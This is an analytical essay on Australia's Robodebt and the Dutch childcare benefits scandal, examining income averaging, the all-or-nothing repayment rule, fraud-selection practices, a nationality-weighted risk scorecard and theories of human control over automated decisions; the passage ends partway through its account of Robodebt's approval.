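# Australia's Robodebt Scheme and the Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal as Failures of Directing Decisions by Policy

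## What it means to direct decisions by rule

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover social security payments the government believed it had overpaid. A computer system took each person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights (income averaging) and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. On that basis the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a class action settlement. During that case the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging.

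In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which ran for some fifteen years up to 2019, the tax authorities stopped the benefit of tens of thousands of parents, wrongly accused them of fraud and ordered them to pay back everything, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Dutch officials did open the files, but they applied an all-or-nothing rule, reclaiming a family's whole benefit when part of the cost was unproven or unpaid. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, out of 69,577 who had applied, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), but the number recognised is now in dispute.

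In both countries, a fairly small group of people set a rule, and an organisation applied it to a great many households whose circumstances hardly affected the result. This is policy-level direction, in which people set the rules, thresholds and targets for a large set of decisions without deciding individual cases. Under decision-level direction, a person makes each decision, or can change it, before it takes effect.

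*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands automated speeding fines. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could write a ticket or give a warning, depending on the impression the driver made. After a reform that year, a camera photographed the number plate, and a central collection agency turned the record into a fine and posted it with nobody involved. People still directed the system by choosing the speed limit and the fine for exceeding it by 15 kilometres an hour, but they no longer dealt with the driver.

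Either arrangement can include case review, in which a person examines the facts and circumstances of one case and has the power to change its outcome. Both the examination and the power are necessary. Under the new law, a Dutch driver could still appeal a fine to a public prosecutor, who would look at the file. But the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing, as the old system had allowed, so on that point the appeal was not case review. In the Dutch student grants office, officers had the power to change a case but had stopped examining it. By the early 1980s they formally decided every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

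### From caseworkers to software

Large agencies used to leave judgements about a citizen's case to the employee handling it. In his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky called these employees street-level bureaucrats. They include welfare workers, police officers and others who meet citizens directly and have substantial discretion in granting benefits or imposing penalties. Lipsky argued that their daily decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with uncertainty and heavy workloads effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

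Bovens and Zouridis trace the loss of that latitude through two cases, one of which is the student grants office. Its officials once knew most of their applicants. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they sometimes called students to ask how they were doing. They could also be thoroughly arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

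The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each step it automated required it to standardise the step before. Printed templates required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard way of assessing people, which in turn required the same information from everybody. The number of applicants was also growing. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail, and from then on staff typed in forms while the computer produced the decision. Only students who lodged a formal objection reached a human assessor. A decade later students were starting to enter their own data, and typists' jobs were disappearing too. Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a system-level bureaucracy, an agency in which nobody routinely handles individual cases and the key staff are the system designers.

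They expect this mainly where the law already has an "if this, then that" form, one central organisation handles thousands of similar cases, and managers who care about efficiency back the lawyers and system designers. Benefit payments and debts fit this description well, but decisions that require an official to weigh competing interests fit it badly.

*The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on Australian social security, argues that automation itself was never the problem. It credits early digitisation with considerable savings and with preventing the more egregious errors at a time when the agency was losing many of its experienced staff. Equal treatment also improved, since software does not take account of chance observations, such as an applicant arriving by car, as an official might. Dutch research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that the legal quality of decisions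 rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. The same research found most of the errors where the system gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily, which makes having a person work alongside the software a weaker safeguard than it seems.

What the agencies lost is harder to count. A literature review, *Digital discretion*, suggests that moving judgement into software can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. Bovens and Zouridis worry that a rigid system, which ignores the circumstances of a case, can be as arbitrary in its effects as a moody official. They also point out that latitude had moved to the designers, who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to link. The grants office had built one reading of the travel expense rules into its software, and an administrative court did not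 accept that reading. A designer's misreading of the law can harm far more people than a caseworker's, because it affects every case to which the software applies it. To bring case review back into a system otherwise directed by policy, Bovens and Zouridis propose, among other remedies, hardship clauses, through which citizens can draw attention to special circumstances or clearly unjust results, and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess an individual situation on request.

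### Two kinds of error

An agency that looks for overpayments can wrongly accuse people, by demanding money they do not owe, or miss people who do owe. With the same evidence, reducing one error tends to increase the other. If the agency acts on weaker suspicion, it will find more real overpayments but also wrongly accuse more people. Better evidence about each person reduces both errors, but somebody has to gather it, and agencies usually automated to save that labour.

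The sum an agency recovers does not show how many people paid money they did not owe, or how many owed money and were never asked for it. Two offices could each collect 10 million from 10,000 people, even if everyone who paid the first office owed the money, while 4,000 of those who paid the second owed nothing and another 5,000 people who did owe never received a letter. Robodebt's A$751 million total has the same limitation. The Federal Court of Australia observed that many benefit recipients are vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand or challenge a demand, and such people may well pay what they do not owe. The government unlawfully claimed debts from 433,000 people, but that figure is not a count of false accusations either. A debt calculated by averaging is unproven but not necessarily false, and some of those people may in fact have received too much.

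To estimate both rates, an agency has to draw random samples of the people it accused and the people it left alone, and examine each case fully. This sample audit is one source of an error signal, meaning information that shows a rule gives wrong results. Complaints and reversed appeals are other sources. They cost less than an audit but are badly skewed, because people the agency wrongly missed have no reason to complain, and many it wrongly accused never appeal. *The Automated Welfare State* estimates that tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of Robodebt errors. A small number of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that a rule works.

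The Dutch compensation scheme has since made the same two errors with victims that the benefits system made with debtors. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance, a quick first test missed about 14,740 parents whom a full review later recognised as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos, that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny this but said it could draw no well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. That seems too pessimistic, because if the files are sound, reassessing a random sample of 400 would estimate the share of wrongly compensated parents to within about five percentage points.

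### Control without deciding each case

If nobody decides the individual case, it may be unclear whether anybody controls the outcome. The debate on weapons that select their own targets offers a useful answer. Governments and campaigners had agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but not on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions and argues that control requires both.

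The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people meant to direct it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If those facts had been different in a way that matters, the outcome would have been different too. One illustration is an image classifier that was very successful at separating photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the same way, the total amount of money recovered can hide the fact that a system responds to the wrong thing.

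The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person among those who design or use the system. That same person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This case fails the condition because no one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

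The two conditions suit an organisation as well as a machine because they apply to the whole chain of people, procedures and devices behind an outcome. They do not require a person at the moment of decision, and someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control. The reasons the system ought to track may be those of legislators and policymakers far from the scene, so directing decisions by policy can be genuine control.

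Genuine control can also serve a bad end. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and is to blame for that reason. The account also leaves open whose reasons count, which is awkward for a benefits agency. A minister may want savings while the statute sets out who is entitled to what, and a scheme can follow the minister's wishes closely while departing from the statute.

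### What would count as a failure

Directing decisions by policy fails when a rule produces wrong decisions for a recognisable group, judged by the law or by the rule's own purpose, and the people directing those decisions either do not find out or find out and leave the rule unchanged. Scattered wrong decisions do not show such a failure, because no rule fits every case. Harshness alone does not show it either, because a parliament may choose a harsh rule knowing what it will do to people, and the objection is then to the policy itself.

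Case review limits the damage from a faulty rule, and each reversal reveals an error, but review corrects only one case at a time. An agency could cancel the debt of each person who appeals and still send the same letter to everybody else, so its direction of decisions can fail even when its review works. Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry into the Australian scheme, concern the missing link between individual cases and the policy that directs them. One calls for a system that brings tribunal cases with significant legal or policy issues to the attention of senior officials, and another for a process through which managers review and respond to feedback from frontline staff.

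How soon the correction has to come is open to argument. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and continued until November 2019. The *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, found that the shortcomings in the Dutch case were "serious and systemic" and involved all branches of government, but that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work. Eventual correction is a lenient standard, since almost any scheme that ends would meet it. A stricter standard is how many people the rule harmed after the first clear sign of error reached someone able to change it. Applying it requires knowing when each warning arrived, who read it, and what they had the power to do.

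## The Dutch childcare benefit: full repayment and fraud selection, 2005–2019

The Dutch childcare benefit has helped parents pay for registered childcare since 2005. Around 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on how the government used applicants' nationality. The amount depends on the parents' income and the cost of the care. Parents pay the rest, and this personal contribution is small for low-income families because their benefit is large.

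The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions for the benefit and managed its budget. The Benefits Office (Toeslagen), part of the tax administration within the Ministry of Finance, awarded, paid and reclaimed the money.

### Paid first, checked later

Parents could apply for the benefit for recent or future care. The Benefits Office had to pay within eight weeks, before it could check much, and it settled the account after the year ended. Paying first was a political choice. Frans Weekers, who became state secretary (junior minister) for finance in 2010, later testified that politicians had told the office in 2006 to pay whatever parents applied for and check afterwards whether it was right.

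Poor computer systems lengthened the delay. Until 2011 the office could check claims only after it had awarded the benefit, sometimes five years later, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry that heard ministers and senior officials under oath. A parent who misunderstood a condition could therefore repeat the mistake for several years and then owe money for all of them at once. Mistakes were also easier to make than with other Dutch benefits, because entitlement depended on many conditions and the amount depended on many variables, some of which parents had to estimate in advance.

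Parliament passed the general law on these benefits without a hardship clause, so there was no way to soften its effects in unusual cases. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the country's highest administrative court, had recommended such a clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that an office making so many payments should work mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt it. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add a clause but never put it to a vote.

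### The all-or-nothing rule

If parents could not show that they had met every condition, the Benefits Office set their benefit for the whole year at zero and reclaimed everything it had paid. It did this when parents had not paid their full personal contribution, and later also for administrative errors such as a missing signature. By the time the office reclaimed the money, parents had usually spent it on childcare, as the government had intended.

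The office read the conditions in the Childcare Act as all-or-nothing, so a family that failed one of them had no entitlement to the benefit. The General Act on Means-Tested Benefits required people to repay in full whatever they had received without being entitled to it. On this reading, the family had to repay every euro. The repayment rule was fairly strict on any reading, but nothing in the Childcare Act's text or its passage through parliament prescribed the all-or-nothing approach, as a later state secretary acknowledged.

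By 2009, the Benefits Office knew that the law could be read less strictly. It was investigating De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency whose clients paid little or no personal contribution, and asked the State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, whether it could set their benefit at zero. He advised reducing the benefit instead and assessing each family on its merits. He thought parents who had paid some of the contribution were still entitled to some benefit. He also called the strict reading "arguable", provided that parents had the chance to show what care had cost them. The office chose the strict reading because it believed these parents were committing fraud, and did not put the choice to ministers. It is unclear from the parliamentary papers exactly who made the decision.

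Instead the office sought confirmation in court, and the Council of State upheld its approach in a series of rulings. In December 2012 Weekers agreed to ask the De Appelbloesem parents only for the contribution they had not paid. Two days after officials sent him the details, one of these rulings upheld a full reclaim in a similar case, and in February 2013 he accepted new advice to reclaim everything.

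Legal experts disagree about how much freedom the office still had after such rulings. Professor Marseille, a witness at the parliamentary hearings, was convinced that the courts would have accepted a proportional policy if the office had adopted one, though he thought a favourable ruling from the highest court made it psychologically harder to change course. Professor Zijlstra, who wrote a paper for the inquiry, read the rulings as leaving almost no legal room for leniency. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that an agency can revise its own interpretation as a court can, and should do so first because it sees the consequences sooner. Marseille and Scheltema are more convincing about the early years, when no binding ruling yet existed. The Council of State abandoned the strict reading in October 2019 without any change in the statutes.

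Suppose a year of care costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers €9,000 and the parent owes €1,000 but pays only €800. The provider has received €9,800, or 98 per cent of the bill. Under a proportional reading, the parent keeps 98 per cent of the benefit (€8,820) and repays €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent repays the full €9,000. The table adds two variations with the same €10,000 bill.

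| Family | Proportional reclaim | All-or-nothing reclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit €9,000, share €1,000, paid €800 | €180 | €9,000 |
| Benefit €9,000, share €1,000, paid nothing | €900 | €9,000 |
| Benefit €3,000, share €7,000, paid €6,800 | €60 | €3,000 |

The rule treated a parent who had paid most of the share like one who had paid none of it. Because the size of the debt followed the size of the benefit, the poorer family had to repay three times as much as the richer one for the same €200 shortfall. After repaying, the parent in the first row would have spent €9,800 on childcare and received no help. A proportional reading can also be harsher than this one. Marseille gave an example in which the office cuts the benefit by the same percentage as the unpaid part of the contribution, which here would mean a reclaim of €1,800, a fifth of what the office demanded.

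Acting in good faith did not protect parents from repayment. Some agencies advertised "free childcare", and parents did not necessarily know that the law required them to pay a share. In January 2011 the government told parliament that applicants remained responsible for their own applications and could sue an agency that had misled them, although the agency De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months earlier. The Council of State held that parents kept their entitlement if a childminder returned their contribution under a proper gift agreement, so two families could pay the same net amount for the same care and one could keep the whole benefit while the other lost it.

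### The Bulgarian fraud and the savings target

In the spring of 2013 Dutch media exposed what became known as the Bulgarian fraud. A criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, obtained citizen service numbers for them and opened bank accounts. It then applied for benefits in their names and collected the money, while the Bulgarians received some cash and a journey home. The gang exploited the practice of paying before checking, but it claimed healthcare and housing benefit, and its method depended on people who did not really live in the country. This was a very different problem from a resident parent with an unsigned contract.

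Policy was already getting stricter before the Bulgarian affair. The 2010 coalition agreement, made at a time of deep spending cuts, promised to recover wrongly paid benefits whatever the level of fraud, and in 2011 the government announced fraud fines of up to 100 per cent of the sum involved. After the affair, Weekers and two senior officials told Benefits Office staff in person that enough was enough. The tax administration set up a special management team on fraud in May 2013, and a month later the cabinet created a ministerial committee on the subject, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte.

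That committee's letter to parliament in late 2013 distinguished deliberate fraud from honest error and called for proportionate action. By then, according to the Dutch House of Representatives, the hard approach at the Benefits Office was already fully under way, and the committee had virtually no influence over it. Weekers had warned parliament that law-abiding citizens might also be affected, for example by waiting longer for their money, but he did not mention that they might have to repay it all.

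A plan known as the business case gave the Benefits Office a lasting financial incentive to continue the new approach. The office received €25 million a year for extra checks, including €16.5 million from the childcare budget of the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, and had to earn back the full sum each year by reducing the amount of benefit it awarded incorrectly. The plan paid for 100 full-time posts from April 2014, and the office's directors ran it on this basis until 2019.

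A wrongful refusal counted towards this target as much as a justified one. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on discrimination in the scandal, describes the result as a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a broader inquiry into fraud policy, likewise found that business cases encouraged agencies to look for more fraud even where there was none. Gerard Blankestijn, who headed the Benefits Office at the time, however, testified that most of the proceeds came from ordinary work, such as refusing applicants who did not live in the Netherlands, and that "fraud business case" had been a poor name.

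His account may be right about much of the money, but the target still took staff away from handling objections, the office's own means of finding errors. On her second day in the job, in December 2018, his successor had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks because the employees who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on checks to meet the business case.

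### One suspicion, hundreds of families

The tax administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF, "combined team for tackling facilitators") in August 2013. Facilitators were people who organised fraud for others or made it possible. In childcare, they were usually owners of agencies that matched parents with childminders. The team investigated and made recommendations, but only the Benefits Office could stop a benefit. In the team's eleventh case, CAF 11, suspicion of one agency spread to hundreds of parents.

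The case of the childminding agency Dadim began in 2011 with two reports from the municipal health service, which inspects childcare. In other cases the first report came from the police or another part of the tax administration. It might concern inconsistent timesheets, too many children at one address, incomplete contracts, or several applicants who logged in from the same internet address within a short time.

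Staff could then collect data on the agency's clients. The request forms that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained covered each person's name, address, date of birth, sex, up to two nationalities, date of immigration, last declared income, any income drop of more than 10 per cent, children and bank account numbers. From 2014 employees summarised the results in a "quick scan", which included a table of the nationalities in the group. They regarded a homogeneous group as a possible sign of organised abuse. Staff discussed the quick scan at a fortnightly meeting and chose the next step mainly from experience, because there was no fixed policy.

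In late 2013 the CAF team made sixteen visits to Dadim's childminders. On 10 April 2014 a management team at the Benefits Office decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. One of its members, who also worked for the CAF team, issued the order on a form that gave no reasons or inadequate ones. Investigators did not visit the agency to check its records until the end of May. They then discussed the case with the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutors and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim, but the checks on the parents continued.

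The usual method was the "soft stop", which the office used widely until mid-2016. The office set a date on which each of an agency's clients would lose their benefits unless they proved their entitlement before then. This required a large number of documents, and Benefits Office managers had decided in 2013 that staff should check them with zero tolerance and send no reminder if something was missing. In some cases payments stopped without warning. One missing document was enough for a demand to repay several years of benefit.

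Parents who tried to put things right rarely could. According to Amnesty International, those who asked which document was missing or which information was wrong often got no answer. The office took far too long to handle objections, and the staff who did so were not independent of those who had made the first decision. Weekly reports by the CAF team show that case workers doubted from the start that parents were acting in good faith or could prove their claims.

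Senior officials accepted that innocent families would suffer. When the fraud management team evaluated the CAF approach in February 2014, the tax administration's managing director described its typical caseload as 80 per cent bad and 20 per cent good. He later testified that these figures were assumptions, meant as a warning. The head of the tax administration approved the approach anyway. That month the team also lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit, from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. Even on the 80/20 guess, about 60 of the 302 parents in CAF 11 would have been innocent. Nobody had figures to support the guess, which a sample audit would have tested. The plan to put the dilemma to politicians stayed on the team's action list for a long time and then disappeared.

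The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment adopted a similar tactic in 2014. Its project against poorly performing childminding agencies combined quality inspections with reclaiming benefits from parents with faulty paperwork, so that the agencies would lose their income. The ministry already knew that about 80 per cent of the agencies had no timesheets, which made errors in the parents' records almost certain. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister who approved the project, testified that he had seen repayment as an unfortunate side effect of the system and had not realised that officials were using it as a tool, although this was explicit in the project plan.

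CAF investigations into childcare organisations hardly ever led to criminal proceedings. They often ended with parents losing their benefit, even though the team had not set out to pursue parents.

### The risk-classification model

The Benefits Office also used software to choose individual applications for checking. Employees did not review most applications. A computer calculated the benefit and drafted a decision, and once a month the system made all waiting drafts formal and released the advance payments. From 2013 the risk-classification model held some drafts back for an employee to review first. The purpose was reasonable, because errors found at this stage would not grow into large debts by the end of the year.

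The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens used interviews, documents and inspections of the systems to reconstruct how the model worked. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard listing several dozen indicators and the points for each. From time to time, they added new examples and retrained the model. The software applied the scorecard to each new application or change and converted the result into a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its score. The indicators included the distance between the family's home and the childcare location, and whether the applicant held Dutch nationality.

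Being non-Dutch raised an applicant's risk score but could not by itself produce a high one. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two values of the nationality indicator were nine points apart. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish among foreign nationalities. Scorecards and training results document the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it kept no record of earlier training runs, so the authority could confirm only the later period.

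Nationality is legitimately relevant to the benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they have a right to live in the Netherlands. But the indicator was a poor measure of that right. A Polish parent registered with a Dutch municipality and an Indian parent with a valid residence permit could both qualify, yet both received a higher score than a Dutch parent. The authority pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with registration or residence status would have predicted entitlement more accurately and made less use of nationality. This was one of its reasons for judging the practice unnecessary and discriminatory. The Benefits Office had removed the indicator in 2018 because a new training run showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

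The Dutch press reported in 2021 that low income also raised a family's score. If so, the model directed checks towards the families with the most to lose under the all-or-nothing rule, because families with the lowest incomes received the largest benefits.

Few applications reached staff. Each month the software scored all applications, and the 100 with the highest scores went to case workers, according to an employee's statement to the authority. But according to the office's written account, staff in principle checked every application with a score above 0.8, and then the highest of the rest. The employee's account would mean about 1,200 cases a year, in a scheme with more than half a million recipient families.

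The tax administration confirmed in writing that case workers did not know why an application had been selected. This had one advantage, because case workers who could not see that nationality had raised a score could not hold that against the applicant. But it also meant they knew only that something might be wrong, and they had to search the whole file for fraud while already under pressure to find it. They also could not tell when the model had selected a family for a bad reason, so their checks could not easily reveal errors in the model.

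A high score could delay payment and usually led to a letter asking for supporting documents. If an employee approved the application in full or in part, the office released the benefit and paid the arrears. Because a person examined each selected case, the authority did not classify the process as fully automated decision-making, which European data protection law restricts.

Amnesty International judges the model more severely. It calls the use of nationality racial profiling, and it describes the model as a black box that could change how it worked on its own, without explicit programming. Its analysis of the use of nationality relies heavily on the data protection authority's findings but goes further in its legal conclusions. The authority's evidence suggests the technology was simpler than Amnesty describes. The office could hand over eight scorecards, dated between March 2016 and April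 2019, on which every indicator and its points were legible. People inside the office could have read them and asked why nationality was on the list. Case workers and parents could not see how the model worked because nobody showed them the scorecard.

How staff chose the examples of incorrect applications matters as much as the indicators. If the examples came from earlier checks, they would have included families whose only fault was an unsigned contract or a small unpaid contribution, because the office treated those as grounds for losing the whole benefit. A model trained on such cases learns to flag people who struggle with paperwork as well as people who cheat.

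### Nationality outside the model

Staff also used nationality directly in fraud investigations. In July 2013 the Benefits Office ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to see whether any group had suddenly become more active. Employees later deleted the results, so nobody can establish how often the count took place.

Two investigations in early 2014 selected applicants by nationality. The tax administration had found false claims for charitable deductions in 120 to 150 tax returns that it could link to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam, and it suspected that somebody was exploiting the people named on the returns. The Benefits Office responded by requesting data on everybody with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for any benefit, 6,047 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. Its own quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. After two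 citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud became active again, the office also pulled the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013. It classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them a letter. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no evidence that nationality had ever been useful in a childcare fraud investigation. The office stopped requesting nationality data for this purpose in June 2019.

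The CAF team did not use the risk-classification model to choose its cases, but it sometimes looked up the scores of an agency's clients to add to a suspicion it already had. A higher score for a foreign parent could therefore strengthen the case against a whole group.

### The blacklist and the label of intent

Tax administration staff also recorded and looked up signs of possible fraud by taxpayers and benefit recipients in a database named Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility"), which the Dutch press called a blacklist. An entry could rest on an unproven suspicion, and the people listed did not know about it and so could not contest it. A suspicion could also outlast the inquiry that had prompted it and influence how other staff treated the same person. FSV covered far more than childcare benefit, and the all-or-nothing rule could harm parents who did not appear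 in the database. The administration shut FSV down in early 2020. The Dutch House of Representatives found in its 2024 inquiry that the sharing of unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse.

The official reports describe the consequences of a second mark, the label "intent or gross negligence", in more detail. People who owed money to the Benefits Office could normally ask for a personal payment plan, with monthly instalments based on what the household could afford. After two years the office demanded no further payments, although it could still deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. The office refused such a plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from intent or gross negligence, and the parent then had to repay the full amount in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the €9,000 debt in the example above,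 that is €375 a month from a family whose income was low enough to qualify for a large benefit.

Parents who could not pay risked the seizure of their car or the forced sale of their home. The office generally kept collecting from people with the label indefinitely. These people could also lose access to debt counselling, and the organisations that would otherwise have helped them saw them as deliberate fraudsters.

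Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019, most of them over childcare benefit, according to figures that the Dutch House of Representatives took from government letters. Officials estimated from past experience that the office had refused about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan on this ground, in many cases without a second person assessing the decision. A common reason was that a parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped.

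In 2020 the government examined a random sample of these cases and found the label unjustified in 94 per cent of them. The check applied present-day criteria and counted a label as unjustified if clear evidence was lacking, if staff had not properly recorded the reason, or if they had not told the parent what it was. The figure therefore shows that the office could seldom justify an accusation with such severe consequences, but not that 94 per cent of these people had acted honestly. The government could have carried out a similar sample audit in any of the preceding years.

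The tax administration also applied a financial threshold for the label, and childcare debts crossed it more often than other debts because they were so high. An official memo of February 2016 proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, without any verification, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The inquiry could not establish what became of the proposal. The proposal would have covered a parent who had failed to pay €200, because the all-or-nothing rule had turned that shortfall into a debt of €9,000. Under a proportional reading, the same parent would have owed €180.

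### What staff could not weigh

Employees were involved at many points in this system. They compared contracts, timesheets, invoices and proof of payment with the parent's claim. They could phone the applicant, write to ask for more documents or invite the applicant to a counter. If the file was complete, the office released the payment.

When a file was incomplete, the employee could establish that it was incomplete but could not take the reasons into account. It did not matter whether the gap was €200 or the entire contribution, whether the parent had trusted an agency's promise of free care, whether the child had plainly been in care all year, or how the repayment demand would affect the household. The Benefits Office held that the law and the court rulings left no room for such considerations, so the work was not case review, however long it took.

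The all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debts. A family could face a demand for full repayment without being suspected of fraud or selected by software, because a routine check after the end of the year could uncover a shortfall. If the office had reclaimed proportionally, families under investigation would still have faced stopped payments, demands for documents and long delays, but the family in the example would have owed €180.

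The group approach harmed parents in a different way, by stopping their benefit payments before anyone had examined their cases and making them prove their innocence by a deadline. Even a family with perfect records could have to pay the full price of childcare, or do without it, while the office reviewed its file. The approach also subjected many more families to the all-or-nothing rule and to stricter checks than most parents faced.

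The risk-classification model had a narrower effect than its prominence suggests. If staff received about 100 cases a month, the model could have selected roughly 8,400 from 2013 to 2019, fewer than a fifth of the nearly 44,000 recognised victims. This estimate is rough because staff may have checked more cases under the 0.8 threshold and the office had already been reclaiming benefits for years before the model existed. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The model's distinctive harm was unequal treatment. If two parents had the same gap in their paperwork and the same scores on every other indicator, the one without a Dutch passport was more likely to receive the letter that led to a demand for the whole year's benefit.

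## How Robodebt was designed and approved, 2014–2015

Australian benefit agencies had used data matching and income averaging since at least the mid-1990s. Human Services compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that recipients had declared while on benefit. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, staff examined about 20,000 of the resulting discrepancies a year, choosing the largest and those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employers to supply more detailed pay records before any debt could be raised.

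Officers needed those records because the Social Security Act bases benefits on income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little, even if they earn more later in the year. Officers averaged income only as a last resort, when they had investigated and still could not establish the fortnightly pay, for example because the employer had closed. Recipients often agreed that the averaged figure was about right. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in approving or defending Robodebt, found that this older practice had apparently caused few overestimates and few if any complaints. Officers were in effect reviewing each case, which was slow.

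### The backlog and the savings

In November 2014 a Human Services manager reported that data matching had produced matches for 260,000 people in the latest financial year and that the department had enough staff to review about 30,000 of them. The department also counted 866,857 matches from 2010–11 to 2012–13 that nobody had begun to review. Reviewing those at 20,000 a year would have taken 43 years.

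The department's compliance branch had been working on a shortcut since early 2014. A paper from that March already contained the main idea of showing people the tax data, warning them that it might create a debt, and applying it if they did nothing. Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, asked in an email why the department needed to further verify data from a trusted third party. By January 2015 the plan was an online process covering all 866,857 matches, with estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion.

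The savings depended on removing staff from the process, since paying officers to telephone that many people and write to their employers would have been too expensive. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the employees who set up the system deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

The estimate also rested on the assumption that a discrepancy meant a debt. But the tax data gave only a total for the period the employer had named, which could be the whole financial year. Someone who worked from July to December and honestly claimed benefits from January could appear to have hidden income.

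There was also reason to doubt how much money was left to find. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the 20,000 or so files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of that year's overpayments by value. The remaining cases may still have been worth reviewing, as Ryman had noted in April 2014 that the 2011–12 file contained tens of thousands of high-risk cases. But the expected A$1.2 billion works out at nearly A$1,400 for every match. Figures that Social Services compiled in January 2015 show that 803,266 compliance reviews in 2013–14 produced 103,779 debts (13 per cent of reviews) worth A$356 million, or about A$440 per review. Those reviews covered many kinds of check, so the comparison is rough, but Human Services was expecting about three times the usual yield from cases its officers had left until last.

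Internal modelling pointed to a problem with the method. When staff applied averaging to the 2010–11 matches in November 2014, 94 per cent came out as overpayments. A memo the following month recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent. Errors for individuals could be much larger, because increases and decreases partly offset each other in the total. If averaging raised one person's A$1,000 debt to A$1,500 and cut another's to A$760, the total would rise by 13 per cent, but both debts would be wrong.

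Lawyers in Human Services had raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts in July 2014, and suggested telling people about a possible debt without quoting an amount. Ryman thought this would defeat the purpose. An assistant director in the branch later testified that the consensus after talks with the lawyers was that inaccurate debts already occurred, and that internal review and appeals dealt with them effectively. Relying on reviews and appeals made the people who received the letters responsible for catching the errors.

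### Advice that came too late

Human Services described the idea to Social Services at a meeting on 14 October 2014. Two Social Services officers who attended meetings that month told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had thought it laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. They did not say so to Human Services, which took the response as encouragement.

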